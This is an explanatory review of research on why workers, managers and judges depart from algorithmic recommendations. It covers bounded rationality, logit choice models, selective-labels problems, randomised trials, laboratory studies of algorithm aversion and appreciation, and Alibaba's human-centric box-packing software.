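# Why people depart from algorithmic recommendations in logistics and transport

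## Why people depart from an algorithm's advice, and how departures are measured

At warehouses run by Cainiao, the logistics division of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, workers pack customers' orders using software-generated instructions that specify which items go into which box and in what sequence. Workers usually follow these instructions, but sometimes they use a larger box than recommended. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that these switches increase packing time and material costs. They also found that some deviations come from workers who have information the software lacks and a better solution.

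Software may propose the next stop to a courier, an order quantity to a shop manager or a road to a driver. A recommendation is a proposed action that a person may carry out, change or ignore. Adherence means doing what the software recommended, and the adherence rate is the share of recommendations that people carry out. A deviation is any action that differs from the recommendation, whether or not it turns out better. An override is a deviation that the person enters into the system, such as when a manager types in a different price.

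### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Much of the thinking about why competent people depart from a calculated optimum goes back to Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he saw no evidence that people make complex choices the way economists then commonly assumed, by putting a value on every possible outcome, ranking all the outcomes consistently and attaching probabilities to them. He proposed treating a person's limited computing capacity as one of the constraints of the problem, like the limit on how fast a person can run.

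Simon's main simplification was to grade outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, instead of by fine gradations of value. Suppose someone selling a house receives offers one at a time and must answer each before the next arrives. To set the best possible acceptance price, the seller would need to know the probability distribution of all future offers. Real sellers use a cruder method. They start with a high acceptance price, adjust it as offers come in, and take the first offer that meets it. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. Searching for a satisfactory option can take far less effort than searching for the best one. In two chess positions that Simon tried himself, there were about 10^24 legal continuations within the next sixteen moves, but a search for a good move needed fewer than 100 of them.

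The 1955 article describes this procedure without naming it. Simon's term for it was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. *Bounded Rationality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Wheeler, 2024), dates the broader term "bounded rationality" to 1957. The term means deciding with limited time, information and computing power, so that choices are reasonable but not always the best available.

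Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways to satisfice: finding the optimum for a simplified world, or finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Neither is better in general. Routing software takes the first approach. It computes the best order of stops on a map that includes estimated travel times but typically leaves out staircases, loading bays and closed reception desks. The courier takes the second approach and looks for a satisfactory order in the actual street. Both are therefore satisficing, and either route could be the better one.

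### Five causes of deviation

The most defensible reason to deviate is private information, meaning relevant facts the person has and the software lacks. A courier may know which street fills with parents at the start of the school day, or when an office has someone to sign for a parcel. This knowledge should matter most where the software has little data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports roughly this pattern at a large retailer, where managers' selective overrides improved forecasts when historical data were scarce or the environment was unusually uncertain.

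People also depart from an algorithm's advice to save effort. The packing software described above aims to use box volume well, but it doesn't account for the extra time and concentration a packer needs for a tight arrangement. Sun and colleagues distinguish these "complexity deviations" from deviations based on information. Rejecting a complicated arrangement can even benefit the company, if the extra labour would cost more than the cardboard saved.

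People may also depart from a recommendation because their goal differs from the algorithm's. Simon observed a similar conflict in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies that jointly ran the city's playgrounds quarrelled over money although both appeared to want the same recreation programme. One administrator thought of a playground as a green space to maintain, the other as a place where children play under guidance. They could not calculate what each dollar contributed to the shared aim, so they judged spending by more immediate aims. Managers at the fashion retailer Zara did much the same when given a system that recommended clearance prices to maximise revenue. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that they based their decisions on stock levels and speed of sale. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each additional week that a product would need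 to sell out was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of deviating, and the paper found no misalignment of incentives there. In the other retailer study mentioned above, overrides did harm when misaligned incentives or pressure from stakeholders shaped them. A driver whom an app sends down a slower road to relieve traffic for everybody else also has a different goal from the software.

Limited attention and computing ability also affect whether people depart from an algorithm's advice, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. People with a heavy workload rely on a routine, and for some that routine is following the software. At Zara's own shops, each additional price a manager had to set was associated with a 6.8% higher probability of deviating and a 22.6% larger deviation. Managers with heavy workloads returned to the rule of thumb they had used before the system was introduced.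 Franchise managers using the same software showed a weak tendency to rely on it more as their workload grew.

The last cause is distrust. People may doubt an algorithm's recommendation even when they have no extra facts, would save no effort by departing from it and have no competing aim. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people rely on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

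A single deviation can have several of these causes, and the record of it looks the same whichever they are. One way to distinguish them is to change something that should matter under one explanation but not another. Zara changed its managers' screen twice. The first change displayed the revenue measure that the system was maximising, and it had no significant effect on adherence. The second added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret, and with both changes in place, adherence among franchises rose by 9.5 percentage points from a base of 46.4%. If most of those deviations had been due to private information about local customers, a clearer revenue figure should have changed little. The result is consistent with managers focusing on the wrong measure, perhaps with some distrust of the system contributing.

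### The logit choice rule

Models of adherence need a way to express that people respond to how good the advice is without responding perfectly. The usual device is the logit choice rule, a formula in which better options are chosen more often but not always. For a choice between following and ignoring a recommendation it reads

P(follow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (advantage − effort)))

where the advantage is what the person gains by following, the effort is what following costs, both in minutes, and k measures how sharply behaviour responds to a difference of one minute. Suppose a route saves 5 minutes, takes no extra effort, and k is 0.2 per minute. The exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of following is 1/1.37, or 73%. If the route also involves an awkward turn that the driver dislikes as much as 3 lost minutes, the net advantage shrinks to 2 minutes and the probability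 drops to 60%. At a net advantage of zero it is 50%. With k near zero people choose at random, and with a very large k they almost always take the better option.

An adherence rate alone does not show why people follow or reject advice. A driver who does not mind the turn but responds weakly to time savings (k = 0.08) would also follow the advice 60% of the time when it saves 5 minutes. Researchers can tell the two drivers apart only by varying the time saved. When theaving is 20 minutes, the driver who dislikes the turn follows the advice 97% of the time, and the driver who responds weakly to savings follows it 83% of the time. The difference matters to a company because it can remove an awkward turn from a route.

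When there are more than two options, the rule gives each one a weight equal to the exponential of its score. The probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) uses this version to describe how couriers in Shanghai choose their next stop, with a score that includes distance, travel time and the optimal route's next stop. The number of options strongly affects how often a courier follows the recommendation. If the recommended stop is 5 minutes better than each of nine others, and k is again 0.2, its weight is 2.72 relative to 1 for each of the others, so the courier chooses it with probability 2.72/11.72, or 23%. This courier deviates 77% of the time, despite being exactly as sensitive to each minute as the driver who followed the recommendation 73% of the time.

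The randomness in people's departures from an algorithm's advice is probably partly real and partly a stand-in for factors the researcher did not record. In a hiring experiment reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) found that participants overrode the algorithm in the category of job where overriding was correct, but did so somewhat erratically. A logit rule describes that pattern reasonably well but does not explain it.

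### Two models of the task

Much delivery software is built on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the order of stops that makes a route through all of them shortest or quickest. The input is a table of travel times between every pair of stops. The solution must enter and leave each stop once and form a single route, not separate loops. Ten stops allow about 3.6 million orders and twenty allow more than 10^18, which is why Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, used the problem as his example of a best answer that exists but that nobody could compute at any realistic size. Computers can now solve the problem for the number of stops a courier makes, but couriers still can't solve it in their heads. A natural shortcut is to drive to the nearest remaining stop each time, but this can give a slower route. Suppose a courier on a straight road has one stop 2 minutes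 to the east, one 3 minutes to the west and one 8 minutes to the east. Choosing the nearest stop each time takes the courier east, back west and then east across the whole road, for 18 minutes of driving, while going west first takes 14.

The travelling salesman problem treats travel times as known and fixed. When chance affects what happens between choices, researchers use the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which each action brings a reward and changes, with some probability, the situation faced next. Simon's 1955 article already contains the central idea, that a choice has an immediate pay-off and also leaves the person in a better or worse position for later choices. Such a problem can be solved by working backwards from the last choice. For example, a house seller might have three days to sell, with an offer of $12,000, $17,000 or $19,000 equally likely each day.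 The seller will accept any offer on the last day, so that day is worth $16,000 on average. On the second day the seller should refuse only the lowest offer, which makes that day worth $17,333, the average of $16,000, $17,000 and $19,000. On the first day the seller should therefore refuse $17,000, even though the same offer would be worth accepting a day later. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the baseline policy is what a person would do without the recommendation. The value of any advice depends on this baseline, because advice is useful only to the extent that it improves on what would have happened anyway.

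### Why followed and ignored advice cannot simply be compared

Even a company with good records can misjudge deviations if it compares the orders on which workers followed the software with the orders on which they did not, because workers may deviate on the harder orders. Suppose a warehouse packs 100 orders. Eighty are easy and take 2 minutes each. The other 20 contain an awkward object, and each takes 6 minutes in the recommended box but 5 in a larger one. If workers follow the software on the easy orders and use the larger box for the awkward ones, the records show 2 minutes per order with adherence and 5 without. Deviation then appears to add 3 minutes per order, although it saved 1 minute on each awkward order.

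The example is made up, but real figures from the online fashion retailer Zalando have the same structure. Zalando's algorithms set prices, and category managers may override them with a discount. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report that products with overridden prices brought in about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit, so they earned about half the company's average profit per euro of sales. Managers choose products that seem to be selling worse than expected, and they can only lower the price, so one would expect thin margins on these products whoever set the price. The figures therefore don't show that overriding halves the margin.

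The packer who takes the larger box leaves no record of how long the smaller one would have taken, and more data of the same kind cannot fill this gap. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision itself determines which outcome is observed. Comparing cases that match on every recorded feature, such as the size and weight of the items, works only if the worker had no other information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the case where the decision maker observes more than the data contain. Without further assumptions, the data then generally yield a range of possible answers instead of a single one. This is a particular problem for studying deviations, because private information is also the best reason a person can have for departing from advice.

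The choice of benchmark can also mislead. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul did not know which navigation tools the Shanghai couriers had. They computed an optimal route themselves and counted departures from it. This count usefully measures how far couriers were from a calculated optimum, but it does not show whether they rejected advice, because they may never have seen the computed route.

### What experiments can identify

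The standard way to measure how much advice changes decisions is to choose at random who receives it. The best-developed example comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a trial in which the judge received a risk score and a recommendation in a random subset of cases. The researchers could compute the recommendation in every case, so they could also measure how often the judge agreed with it without seeing it. The judge agreed in 69.9% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Someone who observed only the second group would report an adherence rate of about three quarters and might overestimate the algorithm's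 influence.

Randomisation also gets around part of the missing-outcome problem. The judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, which the records show, or by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well if released, which they do not. The number of unrecorded errors equals the number of people who would have behaved well if released, minus the number who were released and did behave well. The first number is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The method can therefore estimate how much the advice changes the judge's error rate, but not the error rate itself. In Dane County the advice made no significant difference. The algorithm acting alone is harder to assess because it would have released some people whom the judge did not, so the method gives only upper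 and lower limits on its error rate. These were enough to show that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime.

Such a trial measures the effect of showing advice, not the effect of following it or whether particular deviations were wise. To measure those, a company can wait until a person proposes a deviation and then block it at random. Zalando did this twice with managers' price overrides. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides predicted to do badly by a forecasting measure. Blocking them raised profit. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides of every kind. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly, but overrides with high predicted performance raised profit. The two results are compatible because managers' judgement helped on some products and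 hurt on others, and the company could partly predict which. Had it run only the first experiment, it might have concluded that managers should not adjust prices at all.

Blocking departures is practical for prices, because a computer can carry out the algorithm's choice without the manager. A company cannot easily stop a courier from turning left, but it can randomise whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, did this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received their cases from either a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the manager with the algorithm lowered the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The design compares two complete systems, so it cannot identify which of the managers' choices made the difference.

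### When people change with exposure

All of these designs become less reliable when a person's experience with earlier cases affects later decisions. A trial that randomises case by case assumes that each decision is independent. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways in which this assumption fails. People may respond more to advice when it accompanies more of their decisions. They may respond less when they receive more warnings than they can act on, or when they see the algorithm make mistakes. In the simplest version of the first model, a judge ignores the algorithm's score until it has accompanied more than a fixed share of past cases, then follows it from then on. If that share is 60% and the score is shown in every second case, as it was in the Dane County trial, the judge never reaches the threshold.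 The trial then finds no effect, even though a judge who saw the score every time would always follow it. It is doubtful that anything like this happened in Dane County. An earlier analysis of the trial found no influence of one case on the next, though the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of advice into parts that a trial can estimate separately. The immediate effect is the effect of receiving advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the change that comes from having received it all along. Together they add up to the global effect, which is the difference between always and never receiving advice. If advice improves first decisions by 4 points and habituation lowers them by 5, a short pilot will show a benefit even though the system eventually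 makes decisions 1 point worse. A separate skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the advice after long use and people who never had it. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 dealt with changing behaviour in any way.

Blocking overrides can also change which ones managers propose. A manager who notices that some overrides never reach the shop may stop proposing them or propose bolder ones, and the company is then no longer studying the deviations it wanted to know about.

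Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of decisions. Some people always receive advice, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates, so on any given day people new to the advice can be compared with those who have had it for longer. The estimates are less precise because each comparison uses only some of the participants. For an organisation with few decision makers, they suggest considering a simpler trial in which one group always receives advice and the other never does. This trial measures the global effect but cannot separate people's first reaction from what they learn later.

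## Laboratory experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

A company's records rarely show whether someone ignored the software out of distrust or because they had information it lacked. In a laboratory, researchers can rule out private information by giving subjects the same data the algorithm uses. Subjects who still prefer their own, less accurate forecasts must have some other reason.

### Aversion after seeing an algorithm err

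*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In three, a total of 921 subjects in a university laboratory read the application details of business students and forecast how successful each student had been, as a percentile of the class. The other two recruited 410 and 1,036 people online to forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

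Four of the experiments randomly assigned subjects to one of four groups. One group saw 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, one saw a human's forecasts with the results, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. All subjects then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. Subjects usually made the human forecasts themselves, but in the last experiment another participant made them.

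Human forecasters did worse than the model in every experiment, making 15–29% more error in forecasts about students and 90–97% more in forecasts about airline passengers. But subjects who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they tended to choose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. In the smaller airline experiment, this difference could have been due to chance.

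The size of the effect varied a good deal. When people could bet on their own forecasts of students' success, the correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model was about 0.38, based on the reported test statistics. It was 0.23 when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and 0.12 and 0.15 for forecasts about airline passengers, where the model's advantage was largest.

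People seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model on a five-point scale averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among subjects who had seen only the model perform. Subjects who had seen only their own performance made larger mistakes than the model, but their confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

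Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected it to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. Anyone who expected 30 should have lowered their expectations after seeing a few forecasts. The mistake was choosing instead a forecaster who got about 2 right.

Participants in these experiments had to use the model entirely or not at all, whereas a courier can follow a route for most of the day and depart from it at one stop. The share of participants who chose the model is therefore not an adherence rate.

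### Appreciation before seeing any errors

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Their subjects made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The main measure was the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a person weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163" and changes the guess to 153, they have put a weight of 50% on the advice. A weight of 0% means ignoring the advice, and 100% means adopting it.

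In each experiment, all subjects received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from one or more people. Subjects consistently moved their answers further towards the number when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

| What subjects estimated | Subjects | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
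| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| A song's position in next week's chart | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| How attracted one person would be to another | 286 | 38% | 26% |
| A person's weight, in a university sample | 102 | 50% | 35% |

In both weight experiments and the attraction experiment, the gap was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. Researchers in the field did not expect this gap. Logg and her co-authors asked 119 of them to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers predicted that people would put 14 percentage points more weight on the human advice.

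### What reconciles the two results

The main difference from Dietvorst's experiments is that Logg's subjects had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had Dietvorst's control groups, and Logg and colleagues point out that these groups either preferred the model or were indifferent. Dietvorst's 2015 experiments therefore show how people's trust changes after they see an algorithm make errors. Later authors often wrongly cited them as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms.

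People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 online subjects who had seen no past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but when it was their own estimate, only 66% did. Their confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both cases, so the difference came from how they rated themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found something similar in a study of fact-checking. People made too little use of AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI.

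People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still show algorithm aversion by relying on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 subjects, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person picked at random. An average of 314 estimates should be far better than any one person's guess, so subjects should have adopted it almost completely, but they gave it a weight of 34%. They gave the single person's advice a weight of 24%, when about 50% would have been right.

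In a more recent experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*) had 69 people make forecasts for a city government. After receiving recommendations from two AI systems, subjects gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. People relied on themselves more in older research on human advice, where they typically moved only 30–35% of the way towards an adviser. But two recommendations should move people further than one, so the comparison doesn't show that people now trust AI more.

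People in these experiments relied least on algorithms when they had seen the software make mistakes and when the alternative was their own judgement. Couriers, packers and shop managers work under both conditions. They may also know something the software doesn't, a possibility the experiments leave out.

### Averaging at a fixed weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who have private information that the algorithm lacks. They suspected that people take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they have useful private information. They call this simple rule naïve advice weighting.

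A hypothetical example shows why the rule works badly. An algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of several products. The manager, using the same sales data, always forecasts 20 units too many. The manager also knows that a local festival, which is not in the algorithm's data, will add 60 sales of one product. The manager therefore forecasts 120 units for each ordinary product and 180 for the festival product.

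| Method | Ordinary product (100 sold) | Festival product (160 sold) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 100, error 0 | 100, error 60 |
| Manager alone | 120, error 20 | 180, error 20 |
| Average of the two | 110, error 10 | 140, error 20 |
| Algorithm plus the festival's effect | 100, error 0 | 160, error 0 |

The right weight on the manager's own forecast is zero for the ordinary product and 75% for the festival product, so no fixed weight is right for both. An even split follows the algorithm too little for the ordinary product, where the manager knows nothing extra, and too much for the festival product, where the manager has extra information.

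If one product in ten is a festival product, averaging gives a mean error of 11 units, while accepting every recommendation gives 6. The manager's knowledge of festival products is correct and important, but averaging still makes the forecasts worse overall. Averaging beats the algorithm only if the manager has such knowledge for more than one product in five. This problem differs from distrust, because persuading the manager to trust the algorithm more would increase the error on festival products, where the manager can help.

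Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which subjects saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They found the bias they had expected, and it raised prediction error by 20–61%. Their first remedy, telling people which facts the algorithm takes into account but not how it combines them, reduced error by 25%. A manager who knows that the algorithm includes the season but ignores local events can correct for those events without correcting for the season again. In a third experiment, they tried to get people to stop averaging altogether and deviate from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, as in the last row of the table. This reduced error by 34%.

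A company can also build this separation into the question it asks. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for a complete forecast. The festival manager would then answer "60" rather than "180", and the misreading of the sales data would not affect the forecast. Ibrahim and colleagues prove, for simple models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error.

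People may also fail to notice how much their own information overlaps with the algorithm's. If a manager's forecast and an algorithm's are based on the same sales history, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the information that the AI adds to what the person already has is one of the two main factors in whether assistance helps.

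Radiologists also gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and did not account for the overlap between the two, according to the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The paper concludes that unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing.

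Dividing the work in this way is harder in packing and delivery, where a person has to carry out every recommendation.

### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a way to reduce distrust of algorithms. In three studies with cash incentives, subjects chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Some subjects could change the algorithm's forecasts slightly, and they were considerably more likely to choose it. The effect remained when the changes were tightly limited, and the size of the limit made little difference. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily much.

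The adjustments often made individual forecasts worse. Allowing them can still be worthwhile, because limiting the size of each change also limits the error it can add. In the first of the 2015 airline experiments, the model's forecasts were wrong by 4.5 ranks on average and people's own forecasts by 8.9. If people could move each of the model's forecasts by at most 2 ranks, the average error would be at most 6.5 ranks, still well below 8.9, even if every change was in the wrong direction. In general, the adjusted forecasts are certain to have a lower average error than people working alone if the largest permitted change is smaller than the gap between the model's average error and theirs.

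A tight limit on adjustments also prevents staff from using what they know. A manager who may change a forecast by only 5 units cannot fully account for a festival that adds 60. Tight limits therefore suit work where the company has reason to think most deviations come from distrust. Where staff often have information the algorithm lacks, the company needs either a wider limit or a separate way for them to report it. Route advice has no obvious equivalent of a small numerical change. The closest might be letting a courier swap two neighbouring stops.

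### Short tips learned from data

People may be willing to follow advice but unable to use it, for example when the best way to carry out a long task involves too many rules to learn. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, therefore looked for the single rule that would help most.

Subjects in the experiment managed a virtual kitchen. They assigned chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tried to complete four burger orders in as few time steps as possible. The chef chops and cooks quickly but plates slowly, while the server plates quickly but chops and cooks slowly. Sometimes it is best to leave a worker idle until a more suitable job comes up, which many players find unnatural.

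The researchers treated the game as a Markov decision process. This let them calculate Q, the score a player would get by taking a given action in a given situation and playing perfectly from then on. A tip has the form "in situations of this kind, do that". To value a tip, their program went through decisions that earlier players had made without advice and added up what the tip would have changed:

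value of tip = sum of [Q(situation, tip's action) − Q(situation, player's action)]

The sum covers every recorded decision to which the tip applies. A departure from perfect play that adds no steps contributes nothing to the sum, even if it occurs in every game. One that adds 4 steps and occurs in half the games contributes 2 steps per game, so a tip that prevents it ranks higher. The method assumes that players who receive the tip will still face roughly the same situations as before, which held well enough in this game.

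The researchers recruited 2,328 new players online to test the tips. Of these, 1,317 played three rounds with the full kitchen. The other 1,011 played two rounds with the full kitchen and then four without the chef, so they had to unlearn some of what they knew. The researchers randomly gave each player no tip, the program's tip, the tip that earlier players had most often recommended, or a tip from a simpler program that copied frequent actions in perfect play, whether or not they mattered.

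With the full kitchen, players who received the main program's tip finished the last round in an average of 22.5 steps (perfect play takes 20). About 35% of them played perfectly, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. The benefit was greater without the chef. Players with the tip took 37.1 steps in the last round (perfect play takes 34), and 19% played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to play as well as the tipped group did in its first.

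The simpler program's tip for the kitchen without a chef was "Sous-chef should plate twice". The tip is part of perfect play, but players who received it did worse than players with no tip. Plating comes at the end of the game, when it is too late to save much time, and the bottleneck was cooking. Correct advice can evidently hurt performance if it draws attention to the wrong decision.

The successful tip was "Server should cook twice". Players had just learned that the server is a slow cook, and many ignored the tip at first. They followed the earlier players' tip, that the server should cook once, more often. But players without any tip had the server cook once about as often, so that tip mostly described what people would have done anyway. Players were slow to accept the better tip because they didn't believe it would work. Algorithm aversion cannot explain the delay, since nobody knew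 whether a tip came from a person or a program.

Adherence to the tip "Server should cook twice" more than doubled over the four rounds. "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive," one player wrote, but added that trying it had paid off. These players also increasingly discovered parts of perfect play that the tip did not mention, such as having the server chop once.

The program chose the tip that would help most if people followed it, without estimating how many would. This worked in this game, but the best choice can depend on how many people follow each tip. In a hypothetical example, a tip that saves 6 steps and that 30% of players follow saves 1.8 steps per player on average, while a tip that saves 1 step and that 90% follow saves 0.9. If only 10% followed the first tip, it would save 0.6 steps on average, less than the second.

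### Online subjects and experienced staff

Many of these subjects came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. They had little experience of the work and at most a few dollars at stake. Logg and colleagues compared 301 such subjects with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. Both groups estimated a person's weight and the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by mid-2017.

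The online subjects again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% that is usual in research on advice. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people. When it came from an algorithm, the online subjects' forecasts were more accurate because they used the advice, and any knowledge of world politics the professionals had did not make up for ignoring it.

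This is weak evidence about accuracy because it rests on three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving the sanctions a 12% chance shortly before they happened. The professionals were also older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men. Still, the finding that experienced people take less advice fits earlier work, including a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse. Experienced staff will therefore probably follow advice less often than online subjects do.

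These experiments do not show that experienced staff are wrong to deviate. In the experiments on aversion, the subjects had the same data as the model, so those who preferred their own forecasts were almost certain to do worse. A courier who has worked the same streets for ten years knows things that no routing system has recorded. The radiologists are a better comparison because they were experienced and had information of their own, yet they still combined it badly with the AI's predictions. The tendency to overweight one's own judgement probably carries over from the laboratory to the workplace, but how much harm it does has to be measured there.

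Laboratory subjects can also check an algorithm's advice more easily than couriers can. In the 2015 experiments, subjects who saw both forecasters could compare each one with the true result. Couriers find out when a recommendation they followed was bad, but if they reject a good one, they usually never learn how long that route would have taken. They can therefore see more of the software's mistakes than their own, and their distrust may last longer than it would in a laboratory that showed people both kinds of mistake.

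## Box sizes in Alibaba's warehouses

Packers at Alibaba's warehouses rarely depart from the software's advice. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* found deviations on 5.8% of packages, whereas Zara's franchise managers rejected more than half of the recommended prices before the company changed their screens. But a large warehouse packs so many orders that even a low rate produces many deviations, typically switches to a larger box. Sun and colleagues changed the instructions to allow for what packers were likely to do, rather than trying to make packers follow them more closely.

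### Fitting an order into a box

The software has to solve a form of the bin-packing problem. *A Novel Bin Design Problem and High Performance Algorithm for E-commerce Logistics* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines the classical version as packing a set of rectangular items into as few boxes of fixed sizes as possible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who worked at Cainiao, studied the related question of which box sizes a warehouse should stock to minimise the total surface area of the boxes, which is roughly the amount of cardboard.

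The software must work out an arrangement as well as a box, because the items' total volume does not show whether they will fit. Suppose a box measures 30 × 20 × 10 cm and an order contains three rigid items measuring 20 × 15 × 10, 20 × 15 × 6 and 18 × 15 × 3 cm. Together they fill about 94% of the box. They fit if the packer places the largest item at one end, with its 20 cm side running across the box, and stacks the other two beside it. If the packer instead lays the largest item lengthways, the second item will not fit. In a box 5 cm taller, all three items fit even after that mistake, because the second item can stand on its edge and the third can lie on top of the first. The taller box needs about 23% more cardboard.

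### Why packers choose a larger box

Packing algorithms generally treat items as rigid blocks of known size, but the packer handles the real items. A supplier may have started shipping a scarf in a stiff gift box that will not fold, or someone may have measured a lamp without its protective foam. Even a skilful packer then can't close the recommended box, and choosing a larger one is an information deviation. The packer may also know that a smaller box will do, for example because a jacket compresses to half its recorded thickness.

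In a complexity deviation, the items would fit, but the packer does not arrange them as instructed. Sun and colleagues attribute this to workers' "aversion, inability, or discretion". A packer may dislike fiddly arrangements, be unable to reproduce one, or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Miller (2020) writes in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from the business school where one of the researchers worked, that orders with many items or unusual shapes are harder to pack as instructed. The packer in the example who laid the first item the wrong way could empty the box and start again, or satisfice by taking a larger one.

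The two kinds of deviation call for different responses. If the recorded dimensions are wrong, the warehouse should measure the product again, which would correct every later order that contains it. New measurements will not help if the arrangement is too difficult. Patterns in the switches can suggest which problem the warehouse has. Wrong dimensions should cause switches wherever a particular product appears, even in simple orders, while difficult arrangements should cause them when many items nearly fill the box, whatever the products are.

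Distrust of algorithms is a less obvious explanation in this workforce. UCLA Anderson Review describes another experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, in which workers collected items using lists that appeared to come from either an algorithm or a person. Those who believed an algorithm had assigned their work were 17.9% more productive, and workers considered the algorithmic process fairer. But these workers were not choosing boxes, and someone can think an algorithm assigns work fairly and still doubt its choice of box.

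### Predicting the switch

The redesigned software, which Sun and colleagues call a "human-centric bin packing algorithm", predicts which packages are likely to make a worker switch to a larger box. It uses a machine-learning model trained on the warehouse's existing records of which box the software recommended for each order and which one the worker used. When a new order arrives, the original algorithm first finds a box. If the model predicts that a switch is likely, the package becomes a "targeted package" and the software recommends a larger box from the start. All other packages keep their original recommendation.

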